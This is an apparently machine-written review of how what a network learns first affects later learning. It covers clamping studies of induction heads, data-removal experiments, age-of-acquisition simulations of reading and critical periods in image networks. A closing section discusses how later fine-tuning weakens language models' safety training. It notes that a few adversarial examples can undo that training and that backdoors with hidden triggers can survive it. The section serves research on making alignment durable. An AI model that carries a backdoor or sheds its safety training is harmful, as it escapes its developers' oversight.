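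Singh and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on sequences like this, with images of handwritten characters in place of A and B. The labels were random in each sequence, so a model could succeed only by using the information in that sequence. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a while, as the model chose between the two labels in the sequence, then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

The two-weight network has a similar slow start when a and b both begin near 0.03, and their product takes 3.45 units of time to reach half strength. If an experimenter clamps b at 1, the equation for a becomes da/dt = 1 − a, and the product reaches half strength in 0.66 units with no slow start. If clamping one part of a network removes a plateau, this suggests that the clamped part and the remaining part were slowing each other down.

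Singh and colleagues clamped different steps of the induction circuit in turn.

| Clamped from the start | Course of learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a rise over about 200,000 iterations |
| A first-layer head's attention to the previous item | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer step | Plateau, then a rise over about 75,000 iterations |
| Everything needed to find the right label | Smooth, with no plateau |
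| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a rise over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and copying the label | Nearly smooth |

They conclude that the sudden rise comes from three interacting parts: the first-layer step, the matching of records, and the copying of the label. Earlier work had focused on the first two. Clamping also showed which part caused a delay. Adding character classes slowed the matching but not the copying, and adding possible labels slowed the copying but not the matching.

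Testing saved checkpoints would not have revealed this. Singh and colleagues inserted a perfect version of either the previous-token attention or the matching step into each checkpoint from a normal run, and performance still rose suddenly in both cases. In a normal run, the missing parts have already slowed the learning of the part the experimenter wants to test, and perfecting them afterwards cannot undo that.

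Clamping measures how much sooner the rest of a circuit forms when one part is ready in advance. A slightly different question is how learning would go without that part. To test this, Singh and colleagues disabled all but one of the eight second-layer heads throughout training. Each head could learn the task by itself, but later than the full set did. Once the network had been trained with all eight heads, removing any head except the strongest made almost no difference, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1%. So the extra heads sped up learning even though the trained network hardly relied on any one of them.

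*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer in which removal did not harm learning. Three of the model's 19 adjustable quantities make up the induction head. When training could change only those three, the induction head formed slightly faster than usual, so its formation did not depend on the other 16.

Clamping can have side effects. Singh and colleagues first tried copying the finished first-layer weights from other trained networks. Every donor's first layer performed the previous-token step, but the second layer learned much faster if the donor had started from the same random weights as the recipient. The second layer has to learn where the information is in the first layer's activity, and a donor with the same starting weights makes this easier. An experimenter who used only such a donor would overestimate the benefit of the previous-token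 step itself.

They therefore clamped activity instead of weights, but this also had side effects. Clamping the first-layer step kept its output separate from the original input, whereas the two are normally mixed, and this made the remaining task a little easier. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous item severely slowed learning, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying.

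### Removing part of the pretraining data

When nobody knows which representation matters, an experimenter can remove data instead. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, pretrained 7,540 ResNet-18 image networks, each on a random 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and trained each one further on a new task. The influence of a class C on a test image t is

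influence = average of f(t) over models pretrained with C − average of f(t) over models pretrained without C,

where f(t) is the probability that the model gives to the right answer for t. If models that saw the class "tailed frog" give a picture of a frog an average of 0.80, and the others give it 0.74, the influence is 0.06.

Jain and colleagues used random halves because removing one class at a time would usually change very little. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, for example, so the others can make up for the loss of any one. Random halves only reduce this problem, because a model trained without one breed has still seen about 50 others. Every breed could therefore have a small influence even if the dogs as a group were essential.

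For CIFAR-10, the most helpful classes, such as "tailed frog" and "sorrel horse", were closely related to the new ones. Less obviously, "starfish" most helped with images of a similar shape, and "rapeseed" with images of a similar yellow-green colour. This suggests that the new task used general visual features from those classes.

A class with a negative influence may still be useful. Every model was trained on exactly 500 classes, so leaving one out meant putting another in. If the effects of classes add up, the formula gives a class's effect minus the average effect of the others, so a class that helps less than the others do on average gets a negative value. Jain and colleagues therefore tested the estimates by removing classes from the full dataset without replacing them. Removing the classes with the highest estimated influence lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy far more than removing random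 ones. Removing those with the lowest raised it from 81.2% to 83.6%, so some classes were harmful. Removing the lowest-ranked classes also raised accuracy on photographs of pets from 83.4% to 87.6%, but did not improve accuracy on flowers.

Pretraining only on ImageNet classes obviously related to the new task usually gave worse results than pretraining on all of ImageNet. On photographs of cars, the related classes gave 21.7% and the full set gave 39.6%. Seemingly unrelated classes may supply useful features, but the related classes also contained fewer images, which may explain part of the gap.

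In these experiments, Jain and colleagues froze the pretrained features and trained only a new output layer. A class might matter less if the network could learn replacement features. Removing a class from the pretraining data may also change many features at once, so the class's influence is evidence about the data, and we can only guess which representation was responsible.

### Changing how or when the data appears

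Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, changed how the pretraining text presented information instead of removing it. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each containing six facts, such as the person's university and employer. After pretraining a model on the biographies, they fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the rest.

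When the model trained on one biography per person, it memorized the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with five biographies per person that differed in wording and sentence order. Even when each person's single biography appeared 1,350 times, fine-tuning barely helped the model answer questions about people outside the fine-tuning set.

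With varied text, a nearly linear probe could identify all six facts from the model's activity just after the person's name. With a single biography, the probe could identify the employer only just before the text stated it, apparently because the model had learned to predict it from the preceding sentences. Changing the text therefore changed both the representation and the success of later learning. This is stronger evidence that the representation affected later learning than a correlation across facts that already differed, but it isn't proof, because varied text may change other things too.

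A language model that learns "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can often answer that people in his city speak Japanese. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) propose that a model learns to draw such conclusions when it reads the implications of facts it already knows. If so, the model has to learn the facts before it sees their implications, and they tested this by changing the order of the data.

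Feng and colleagues tested this by continuing the pretraining of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When all the implications came before the facts, the models did not learn to draw the same kind of conclusion from new facts. Changing the order also changes which material the models saw most recently, so forgetting might contribute. But the researchers could also transfer what the models had learned by adding and subtracting weights, and the resulting model predicted counterfactual implications. This supports their view that training on implications builds a reusable mechanism, but only if the models have already learned the facts.

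### Predicting without intervening

Predicting how well later learning will go by inspecting a pretrained representation would take much less compute, but none of the ten summaries Yang and Park tried on their pretrained models was reliable. Measures of the map's geometry correlated with the final score at no more than 0.16 in either direction. The best predictor was how well a linear probe could read the answer to the angle task from the model's activity before any fine-tuning. It correlated with the score at 0.32, or 0.64 when a penalty limited changes to the representation. The 27 models it ranked highest included seven of the best 15, so it was informative but missed more than half of them. Yang and Park's interventions show that the representation matters but don't identify which of its properties is responsible.

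Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found a much stronger relation using a similar kind of probe. They took facts that a language model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. For example, if "crab" replaces "Europe", the model is fine-tuned to answer "crab" for Paris and then tested on Munich. They never told the model the rule, so it could label new places correctly only by using what it already represented about continents.

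Before fine-tuning, they measured how accurately a linear probe could identify the original answer from the model's activity at the subject's name. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with the model's later accuracy on new subjects, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. Every model learned its fine-tuning examples perfectly, so the differences were entirely in generalization.

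The model's ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The correlation with linear readability was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for this ability, how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text, and the numbers of subjects and answers. The fine-tuned models' wrong labels also matched one of the probe's top three answers more often than chance would predict (21.5% of errors against 8.8%).

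The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Mehri and Schütze compared many relations inside one model, and some relations are far easier to read than others. Yang and Park compared many models on one task, and the models' training differed only in the seed. Mehri and Schütze's probe also does nearly the same job as the later learning, since both require sorting subjects into the same groups from the same pretrained representation and generalizing to unseen subjects. A high correlation is therefore less surprising than it looks, though still useful for prediction.

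It also does not establish the cause. Some relations may be more regular than others, for example because towns in one country tend to have similar names, and that regularity could help both the probe and the fine-tuning. To test whether linear readability itself matters, an experimenter would have to change it without changing which facts the model knows, then repeat the fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li came closest to this, but they used invented people and models trained from scratch.

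### Cost and scale

The amount of compute an intervention needs depends mainly on how much pretraining it has to repeat. Jain and colleagues took about 30 minutes to train each ImageNet model on a single V100 graphics processor, so training all 7,540 that way would take about 157 days. The uncertainty of their estimates kept falling until they had about 7,000 models, so they could not have trained many fewer without losing precision. Applying this method to a large language model would require a less compute-intensive way of estimating what each retrained model would do.

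Clamping takes far less compute when the circuit is small. Singh and colleagues ran their experiments on a 2018 laptop, at about seven minutes per ordinary run. They estimate that each step of clamped training takes about three times as much compute as evaluating a saved checkpoint, but the total can be lower if the remaining part learns quickly. In a large model, it is hard to know what a part's working state looks like, and the experimenter must specify that state before training begins.

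Some interventions work in larger models. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suppresses the copying of repeated text throughout training in models with 1 and 2.8 billion weights, by not training on words that an induction head could predict, to study how more abstract forms of learning from a prompt develop when training does not reward copying. Representation distillation requires several models that differ only in their seed, but no new pretraining if suitable models already exist. Yang and Park had ten models of each size only because the developers of Pythia had released them, and do not know whether their results hold for much larger models.

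## Does learning something first matter when total exposure is equal?

Changing the order of training is a milder intervention than supplying or removing a representation. An experimenter can train a network equally on two sets of material but give one set most of its training early. If the network still performs better on that set at the end, the amount of training cannot be the reason. Starting around 2000, psychologists who study reading ran this experiment in small neural networks to find out why adults read early-learned words faster than late-learned ones.

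Researchers needed networks to test this because nobody knows how often a person has met a given word. Earlier studies had usually compared words learned early and late that were equally common in adult texts. Zevin and Seidenberg's *Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks* showed that this matching can fail. In one experiment, the early and late words averaged 23 and 24 occurrences in a count of about a million words, but 477 and 107 in a larger count that included children's books. People had probably had much more practice with the early words over their lifetimes. Zevin and Seidenberg then used the larger count to analyse 528 words, also allowing for properties such as length and how easily a word brings an image to mind. The age at which people learned a word explained at most a further 0.34% of the variation in response times, too little to distinguish from chance.

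However, Monaghan and Ellis (2010), in *Modeling reading development*, cite a study of French in which the age at which people learned a word still predicted reading speed after the researchers controlled for lifetime frequency. In a network, the experimenter sets each word's frequency and doesn't have to estimate it.

### Patterns that arrive late

Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, trained a network on one set of random patterns that stood for words, added a second set later, and kept training on both. The early patterns kept an advantage to the end of training. According to Zevin and Seidenberg, each pattern switched on about a fifth of the network's 100 input units, and the network had to copy it through 50 hidden units to 100 output units, with a tenth of the values changed.

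Those patterns were trained more in total, as well as earlier. In one run, however, Ellis and Lambon Ralph trained the late set slightly more often than the early set once it was introduced, so that the totals matched by the end. *Computational Evidence That Frequency Trajectory Theory Does Not Oppose But Emerges From* (Mermillod, Bonin and colleagues, 2012) reports that the early set still did better. Recent practice can't explain this, because the late set had more of it.

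Ellis and Lambon Ralph attribute the advantage to a gradual loss of plasticity: the same error changes the weights less as training goes on. Each unit turns its total input into an activity a between 0 and 1, and every update that passes through the unit contains the factor a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5, near where untrained units start, but about 0.01 at a = 0.99, so the same error produces an update about one twenty-fifth as large. Early training pushes units towards 0 or 1, which leaves the late patterns with less influence over the weights even if the learning rate never changes.

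Monaghan and Ellis describe a second cause. The network has to learn the late patterns with weights already suited to the early ones, and continued training on the early patterns keeps moving the weights back towards values that suit them. This cause depends on what the network already represents, so an early advantage when total exposure is equal may not be due to timing alone.

It isn't the same as durability either. Once the network had learned an early pattern, Ellis and Lambon Ralph could cut its frequency to a tenth without harm, but removing early patterns from training altogether caused some forgetting. When a late set entirely replaced an early one, the network showed catastrophic interference, in which new learning overwrites old. Coming first therefore protected a pattern only if the network kept practising it. (These scores measure the network's answers, so they could miss a trace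 that would speed up relearning, like the one in the speech networks.)

Even without staged training, patterns that a network learns early tend to end with lower error. In *The Early Word Catches the Weights*, Smith, Cottrell and Anderson trained a small network to copy 200 random patterns at a single learning rate, and found a correlation of 0.75 between when the network learned a pattern and its final error. All the patterns were present from the start and got equal exposure, but the experimenters did not choose the order in which the network learned them. The network tended to start with the patterns that most resembled the others, so those patterns may have been easier throughout training.

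### Equal totals on opposite schedules

Zevin and Seidenberg varied when a network saw certain words while keeping total exposure nearly equal. The network learned to turn the spellings of 2,891 one-syllable English words into sounds. For 54 early words, they set the sampling frequency at 1,000 for the first three tenths of training, lowered it in steps, and kept it at 1 for the last three tenths. Another 54 words, the late words, followed the opposite schedule. After compressing these frequencies, they presented an early word about 41 times in the first tenth of training and a late word about 4 times. By the end, early words had averaged 198 presentations and late words 196. They ran the network ten times and swapped the two lists in half of the runs, so differences between the words could not explain the result.

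They repeated the experiment with oddly spelled words, such as "beige" and "phlegm". Two further simulations used only 68 words and no background vocabulary. In one, early words such as "cob" and "hog" shared no letter or sound in the same position with late words such as "ban" and "pat". In the other, they divided the same 68 words so that the early and late lists used the same letters and sounds. In the table, error is the summed squared difference between the network's output and the correct output.

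| Words | Presentations before the network learned a word: early, late | Result at the end: early, late |
|---|---|---|
| Regular spellings, large vocabulary | Learned all in the first tenth of training | Error 0.50, 0.50 |
| Odd spellings, large vocabulary | 296, 250 | 85% correct, 85% correct |
| 68 words, nothing shared between lists | 242, 270 | Error 0.74, 1.13 |
| 68 words, letters and sounds shared | 262, 52 | Error 1.13, 1.13 |

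Timing made a lasting difference only when the late words shared nothing with the early ones, and even then the network pronounced every word correctly by the end. The number of presentations did affect the final error. Among words whose frequency stayed roughly level, the 25 most common, presented 544 times on average, ended with an error of 0.46, compared with 0.55 for the 25 rarest, which were presented 60 times.

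The bottom two rows also show how much later learning depended on earlier learning. The network needed 270 presentations to learn a late word when the early words had nothing in common with it, but only 52 when they shared its letters and sounds. The words, the schedule and the totals were the same, so the difference of 218 presentations came from what the network had already learned.

The early advantage is a poor measure of how much later learning depends on early learning, because it was absent in the simulation where the late words gained most from the early ones. In that simulation, both lists relied on the same knowledge of letters and sounds, so anything that preserved this knowledge would have helped both. The early words also didn't do better when later words built on them. Their final error was 1.13, compared with 0.74 when the lists were separate. These scores are for whole words,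 so they don't measure whether the features shared by many words became harder to change.

Equal scores could also result from two effects that cancel out, a benefit from early practice and a benefit from recent practice. To check this, Zevin and Seidenberg trained the regular words again at a nearly constant frequency. The error was 0.48, compared with 0.48 and 0.49 for the same words on the early and late schedules, so neither benefit was visible. But they checked only regular words, which the network learned easily on any schedule. For the odd spellings, error on the early words had begun to rise again by the end because those words had become so rare. Forgetting may have masked an early advantage for the oddly spelled words.

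### How realistic was the vocabulary?

Monaghan and Ellis object that more than 95% of the vocabulary in the two larger simulations was in the training set from the start. By the time the late words became common, the network had learned most of the regularities of English spelling from the other words. Even for "beige", it could use what it had learned from "weigh" and "barge". Children, by contrast, start with a few words and add more over years.

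They therefore trained a similar network on 6,229 words, adding the words in 14 stages according to the school grade at which they first appear in reading material. Three million of the five million presentations came after all the words had been added. Words added earlier still had lower error after a regression controlled for total frequency, length, spelling regularity and number of similar words.

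The same was true of two comparison networks in which every word was available from the start, though frequent words tended to come up sooner. In one of these, Monaghan and Ellis assigned word frequencies at random, so the early words could not have been inherently easier. The learning rate was 0.01 for all three networks.

This is evidence that timing matters, but total exposure was equalised only statistically, through the regression. In the comparison networks, a word's frequency largely determined when it first appeared. If the relationship between frequency and error is curved, part of the effect of frequency could appear in a straight-line regression as an effect of entering early.

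In the staged network, the disadvantage of late words depended on whether their spelling was regular. Monaghan and Ellis compared early and late words from an experiment that had matched them for adult frequency. Error was 0.020 higher for late words than for early ones when the spelling was irregular, but 0.005 lower when it was regular. This agrees with Zevin and Seidenberg's smallest simulations, where late words were at a disadvantage only if earlier learning did not carry over to them.

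### What the late items can reuse

Lambon Ralph and Ehsan (2006), in *Age of acquisition effects depend on the mapping between representations*, tested this idea by changing the relation between inputs and outputs while keeping the network and schedule the same. They trained the network on 200 patterns for 5,000 passes through the data, adding half of the patterns after pass 750. The advantage for early patterns was largest when each input had an arbitrary output, as when a person names a picture. It was smaller when the network had to copy random patterns, either exactly or with a tenth of the values changed.

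The advantage nearly disappeared when the patterns were all built from the same ten "consonants" and ten "vowels", most of which the network had to copy unchanged. This task resembles reading aloud, where letters keep roughly the same sound from word to word.

Total exposure was not equal, because late patterns were presented 15% fewer times than early patterns of the same frequency. The shortfall was the same for all four kinds of pattern, but it may have hurt learning more for the harder ones. Frequency also mattered more in these networks for arbitrary patterns than for those built from common parts.

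Lambon Ralph and Ehsan also tested 44 students on 80 objects, with half the students naming pictures of the objects and the other half reading the objects' names aloud. Students named pictures of early-learned objects 226 milliseconds faster than pictures of late-learned ones, a difference of about 20% of the average naming time. Reading speed did not differ reliably between early-learned and late-learned names.

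Mermillod and colleagues controlled volume more closely. Using the same network as Lambon Ralph and Ehsan, they divided 100 arbitrary pairs of patterns into five sets of 20. They trained the network in three periods of 1,000 passes each. The table shows how often each pattern appeared per pass and how the sets ranked at the end.

| Set | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Sum | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
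| Early | 30 | 1 | 1 | 32 | Joint first |
| Decreasing | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 | Joint first |
| Stable | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | Third |
| Increasing | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | Fourth |
| Late | 1 | 1 | 30 | 32 | Last |

The three middle sets had equal totals, and the network did better on those with more of their practice early. The early and late sets also had the same total as each other, but the network got only about 10% of the late set right. For arbitrary pairs in this network, early practice even mattered more than the number of presentations. The early set did better than the increasing set, which had nearly twice as many presentations and was practised more recently.

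The size of the effect probably depends on the settings. The network had only 50 hidden units to encode 100 unrelated pairs, and in the last period the late set competed with 80 earlier pairs. Mermillod and colleagues acknowledge that the late set might have done better if its pairs had appeared more often relative to the others.

When they built the patterns from common parts instead, the network got every set completely right. The early sets still had lower error, but only by a tiny amount.

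The early advantage seems to depend mainly on whether late items contain parts that the network can already handle. A simple rule is not enough to remove it. Lambon Ralph and Ehsan found a clear early advantage when the network had to copy random patterns, even though copying is completely regular. The network had only 50 hidden units to represent each pattern's 100 values, so it had to find a compact code, and a code that suits one set of random patterns helps little with the next.

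*The Early Word Catches the Weights* reports a result that seems to contradict this. The link between early learning and low final error was strongest for perfectly regular mappings. But the order in which the network learned the patterns was an outcome of training in that study. When every pattern follows the same rule, some may fit it more easily than others, and the network could learn those both earlier and better even if timing had no effect of its own.

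### Building on early words, or greater plasticity?

These results do not rule out either explanation from reading research, greater early plasticity or building on earlier words. Chang and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms contribute, but their simulations do not separate their effects.

Their network has representations of spelling, sound and meaning. It first learns to connect the sounds and meanings of some words, as a child does before school, and then learns to read. In one version, they introduced words in an order unrelated to frequency or concreteness. Words introduced later still had higher error. Order explained a further 1.7% of the variation in error for reading aloud, and 2.3% for producing a word's meaning, which they used as a stand-in for recognising a string of letters as a word.

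This separates order from frequency and concreteness, which usually go with it in English. It doesn't separate the two mechanisms, because a late word enters a network that is less plastic and already holds more words. Chang and colleagues note that both accounts predict a larger effect when meaning is involved. They use regression to divide the effect between the mechanisms, according to whether each part overlaps with a measure of how similar the words' meanings are. The design also didn't equalize total exposure. When they added order to the regression, the apparent effect of total frequency changed sign, which shows how much the two measures overlapped.

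A different test in the same study comes closer to measuring dependence on early representations. Connections in the trained network were cut to find out which route it used to get from each word's spelling to its meaning. For words it had known by sound before it learned to read, the network mainly went from spelling to sound and then to meaning. For words it had first met in print, it used this route and the direct one from spelling to meaning more equally. The finished network therefore relied on its older connections between sound and meaning when it read the words it had learned earlier. This doesn't show that it needed them, because a network without those connections might have learned to read the same words directly.

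Separating the two mechanisms would require changing one while keeping the other fixed. Zevin and Seidenberg's two 68-word simulations partly do this. They had the same training schedule and total exposure and differed only in what the late words could reuse, and the early advantage disappeared when the late words could reuse what the network had learned from the early ones. A loss of plasticity that depended only on the amount of earlier training would have affected the late words in both simulations. The effect of plasticity therefore depends on how much the weights still have to change, which is little if the existing features already produce mostly correct outputs for the late words.

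Zevin and Seidenberg suggest that adults' difficulty learning a second language may be an extreme case of the same effect, since a first language predicts little about a second. The speech networks don't fit this suggestion well, because earlier training on German helped them learn French faster and left their final accuracy in French about the same. German and French recordings share many low-level sound patterns, so the French phase may have been more like the simulation with common letters and sounds. Learning grammar or vocabulary might give a different result.

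### Networks that start with blurred images

In the word simulations, the early material was correct and simply came first. Researchers can test for a stronger timing effect, in which later training cannot repair the damage, by introducing a temporary defect in the early data. Biologists call the time when such lasting damage can occur a critical period. For example, a kitten that cannot see through one eye during a certain stage of development may never gain normal vision in that eye.

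In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for critical periods by first training a convolutional network on blurred photographs from CIFAR-10. They blurred each image by shrinking it from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again, which destroys fine detail. After a chosen number of passes through the data, they switched to sharp images and trained for 160 more passes.

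Networks that saw blurred images beyond the first 40 to 60 passes ended with much higher error than normal, up to three times as high. Every network trained at least as much on sharp images as a network that had never seen blurred ones, and the sharp images always came last. So neither a shortage of sharp images nor recency can explain the higher error.

In another version, the blur always lasted 40 passes but started at different times. It did the most harm when it started around pass 30, when a normal network would still be improving quickly. A blur that started late had little or no effect. This is good evidence that timing matters, because the blur lasted equally long each time.

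The learning rate was a possible confound. It shrank exponentially during training in the main experiment, so a network that had seen blurred images for longer probably had smaller updates left to recover with. Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate and still found a critical period, though it unfolded over more passes. A shrinking learning rate can't be the whole explanation, but this change suggests that the training schedule affects how long a network remains able to recover.

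Critical periods also appeared in a ResNet, in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits at a fixed learning rate, and in training with Adam, an algorithm that rescales updates. Adding layers to the convolutional network increased the harm. Increasing weight decay made the period longer and less sharply defined.

### Why blur harms more than flipping or noise

Both the kind of defect and its timing mattered. When Achille and colleagues turned the early images upside down, the network recovered its normal accuracy soon after they switched to upright images. It also recovered from early training with permuted labels, where each category had the wrong name. Neither change removes fine detail, and edges and textures learned from upside-down photographs are still useful for upright ones.

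Replacing the early images with random noise did lasting harm, but clearly less than blurring them did. If the harm came only from missing good images during a sensitive stage, noise should have been at least as bad, because it contains no information about photographs. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurred images mislead the network by teaching it that fine detail does not exist. Later learning then starts from features that work fairly well without fine detail.

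This is negative learning dependence, because the early representation impairs later learning. Starting late on upright images does little harm if the network can reuse features from upside-down ones. Similarly, in the word simulations, learning words late does little harm if they share letters and sounds with early ones. In both cases, the outcome depends on what the network learned first as well as when it learned it.

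Deep linear networks can also have critical periods, even though their units have no upper or lower limits, so the loss of plasticity in units near 0 or 1 can't be the general cause. Competition between strong and weak features, as in the two-weight example, is a more general possible cause. Well-developed coarse features may leave too little error to drive the growth of fine ones.

To see what changed inside the networks, Achille and colleagues measured how sensitive the output was to small changes in the weights. Their measure is the trace of the Fisher information matrix,

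tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²,

where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for image x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The average is over training images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. If the value for a layer is low, small changes to that layer's weights hardly affect the output.

In normal training, the total rose steeply at first and then fell, even as accuracy continued to improve slowly. It peaked at about the time when a temporary blur did the most harm. The middle layers had the highest values in a network trained normally, while the top layer had the highest in one trained on blurred images. If the blur ended early, the values shifted back towards the middle layers, but if it ended late, the pattern across layers hardly changed.

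This suggests that the lower layers had stopped adapting, although the evidence is a correlation between a measure of the weights and the harm. A direct test would reinitialize the lower layers when the blur ends. If the network recovered better than one that kept its old lower layers, the old features would be impairing later learning. If it did no better, the cause would more likely be in the upper layers or the training schedule.

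## What makes a language model's learned behaviour survive further training?

Developers of language models want some of what a model learns in one phase of training to survive the next. Safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, is the closest case to values that researchers have tested. Developers usually teach it after pretraining, in a phase called post-training or alignment, using a tiny fraction of the total training data. Later fine-tuning can weaken it, even when the new data has nothing to do with safety. Safety training normally comes late and uses little data, so this fragility alone doesn't show whether timing or volume is responsible.

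### The pull of the larger dataset

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain the fragility by volume. They start from the fact that a program can use a model's predictions to compress text. A standard code spends −log₂ p bits on a token to which the model gave probability p. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/16 takes four, so better predictions make the code shorter. Ji and colleagues then treat a model that has trained on several datasets as if it were compressing all of them together. Its probabilities are averages over the datasets, weighted by size:

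p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|).

Here D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ the later fine-tuning data. |D| is the size of dataset D, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that fit each dataset by itself.

Suppose a model is pretrained on one dataset, aligned on a much smaller one, and then trained further on a third that is much smaller still. Ji and colleagues prove that as the third dataset grows, the model's compression of the alignment data worsens faster than its compression of the pretraining data. The ratio between the two rates is about the size of the pretraining dataset divided by the size of the alignment dataset, up to a constant factor. With 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to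 end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. They call the model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour elasticity.

The formula includes the size of each dataset but not when it is used in training, so swapping the order of pretraining and alignment would not change the prediction. In real networks the order matters a great deal, because later training often overwrites earlier learning.

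Ji and colleagues tested whether a model returns to its earlier behaviour more easily than it moves on to later behaviour. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, saved three checkpoints from each run, and collected each checkpoint's answers to new questions. Then they trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. But the two directions use different texts, so part of the gap could arise because earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers.

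In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but their safety declined faster and ended up lower. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which they attribute to the model approaching its pretrained behaviour. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and after more pretraining.

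The volume of training data could explain the effect of pretraining, but it doesn't easily explain the effect of safe answers. In the spring comparison, ten times as much safety data should make the spring stiffer, yet here it made the safety behaviour less durable. Ji and colleagues explain that these models had moved further from their pretrained behaviour, so the pull back towards it was stronger.

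They acknowledge that their proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and that cost prevented them from testing elasticity across the whole of pretraining and alignment. In their experiments, the pretraining data was always both larger and earlier, so the results can't separate the effect of volume from that of timing. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to single training examples and proposes that those with the largest gradients cause the most reversion.

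Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trace the rebound to how narrow the model's range of answers is. Let s be the probability that the model gives an aligned (for example, safe) answer. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is

−s·C₊ + (1 − s)·C₋.

C₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, given that the answer will be aligned, and C₋ is the same sum given that it won't be. A negative force pushes the model away from alignment. Suppose s is 0.9 and C₋ is 0.1. The force is then −0.89 if every aligned answer starts with the same token (C₊ = 1), but only −0.08 if aligned answers start with one of ten equally likely tokens (C₊ = 0.1).

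Training on more safe answers could raise s and make the answers more uniform, which would explain why the models trained on the most safe answers deteriorated fastest. The theory also predicts that a strongly misaligned model is easy to push back towards alignment, while elasticity predicts a pull towards the model's behaviour after pretraining. Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of the fine-tuning data in safety experiments, and the results were consistent with their formula.

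The amount of data also doesn't explain why some small additions last. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews studies in which as few as ten adversarial examples undid a model's safety training. In others, researchers planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, and these survived later safety training. They may have survived because ordinary safety data doesn't contain the trigger. Similarly, training leaves a feature in the two-weight network unchanged if the inputs never activate it.

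### Competing evidence during pretraining

The amount of practice a behaviour gets may matter mainly relative to how much evidence the model sees against it. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied rules that small language models learn and then lose within a single pretraining run, even though the data stays the same. One such rule is to use "she" after a girl's name. Given openings such as "Sue cried because", a model with 11.5 million weights preferred "she" to "he" on 94% of test items by update 925, but on almost none by update 3,500. It still preferred "he" after boys' names. A general preference for "he", the more common pronoun in web text, had displaced the rule.

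The rule survived in none of the runs on web text but in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories in which "she" follows feminine cues far more often than in web text. The two collections differ in many other ways, so Li and Sreedhar also varied the evidence for a rule within TinyStories. They changed "an" to "a" before some words that begin with a vowel, leaving everything else the same.

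| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Evidence for the rule, relative to evidence against | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 67% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.00 |

Accuracy on unrelated rules stayed within 0.05 of normal, so the edits did not damage the models generally.

Adding evidence did not have the opposite effect. Li and Sreedhar added sentences pairing girls' names with "she" to the web text, at up to three times the density that sustains the rule in TinyStories. No run both recovered the rule and passed the control tests. They then concentrated the added sentences before the rule normally collapses, but none of the three runs kept it. One run held the rule while the sentences continued and lost it after they stopped.

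Adding examples early in training was therefore not enough to make the rule last. However, the added sentences by design used different names from those in the test, so the models may have learned the right pronoun for those names without applying the rule to others. Model size also mattered in the public Pythia models, where the smallest lost the rule but those with 410 million weights or more did not.

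### Spreading practice through pretraining

Early exposure can still help if it continues throughout pretraining. Feng and colleagues tested this in their pipeline of general pretraining, then post-training on a small specialised dataset, then fine-tuning by a customer. Their main models had 135 million weights and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. In the central experiments, the specialised data was 30, 150 or 300 million tokens about music, and the customer's data was about chemistry. The researchers mixed a fraction λ of the music data into pretraining, from none (λ = 0) to all of it (λ = 1).

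In one experiment, every model was post-trained on music until it stopped improving. At that point, λ barely affected the music loss, but after fine-tuning on chemistry, models with a higher λ had a lower music loss. Two models could therefore look equally good when the developer released them and then forget at quite different rates during further training.

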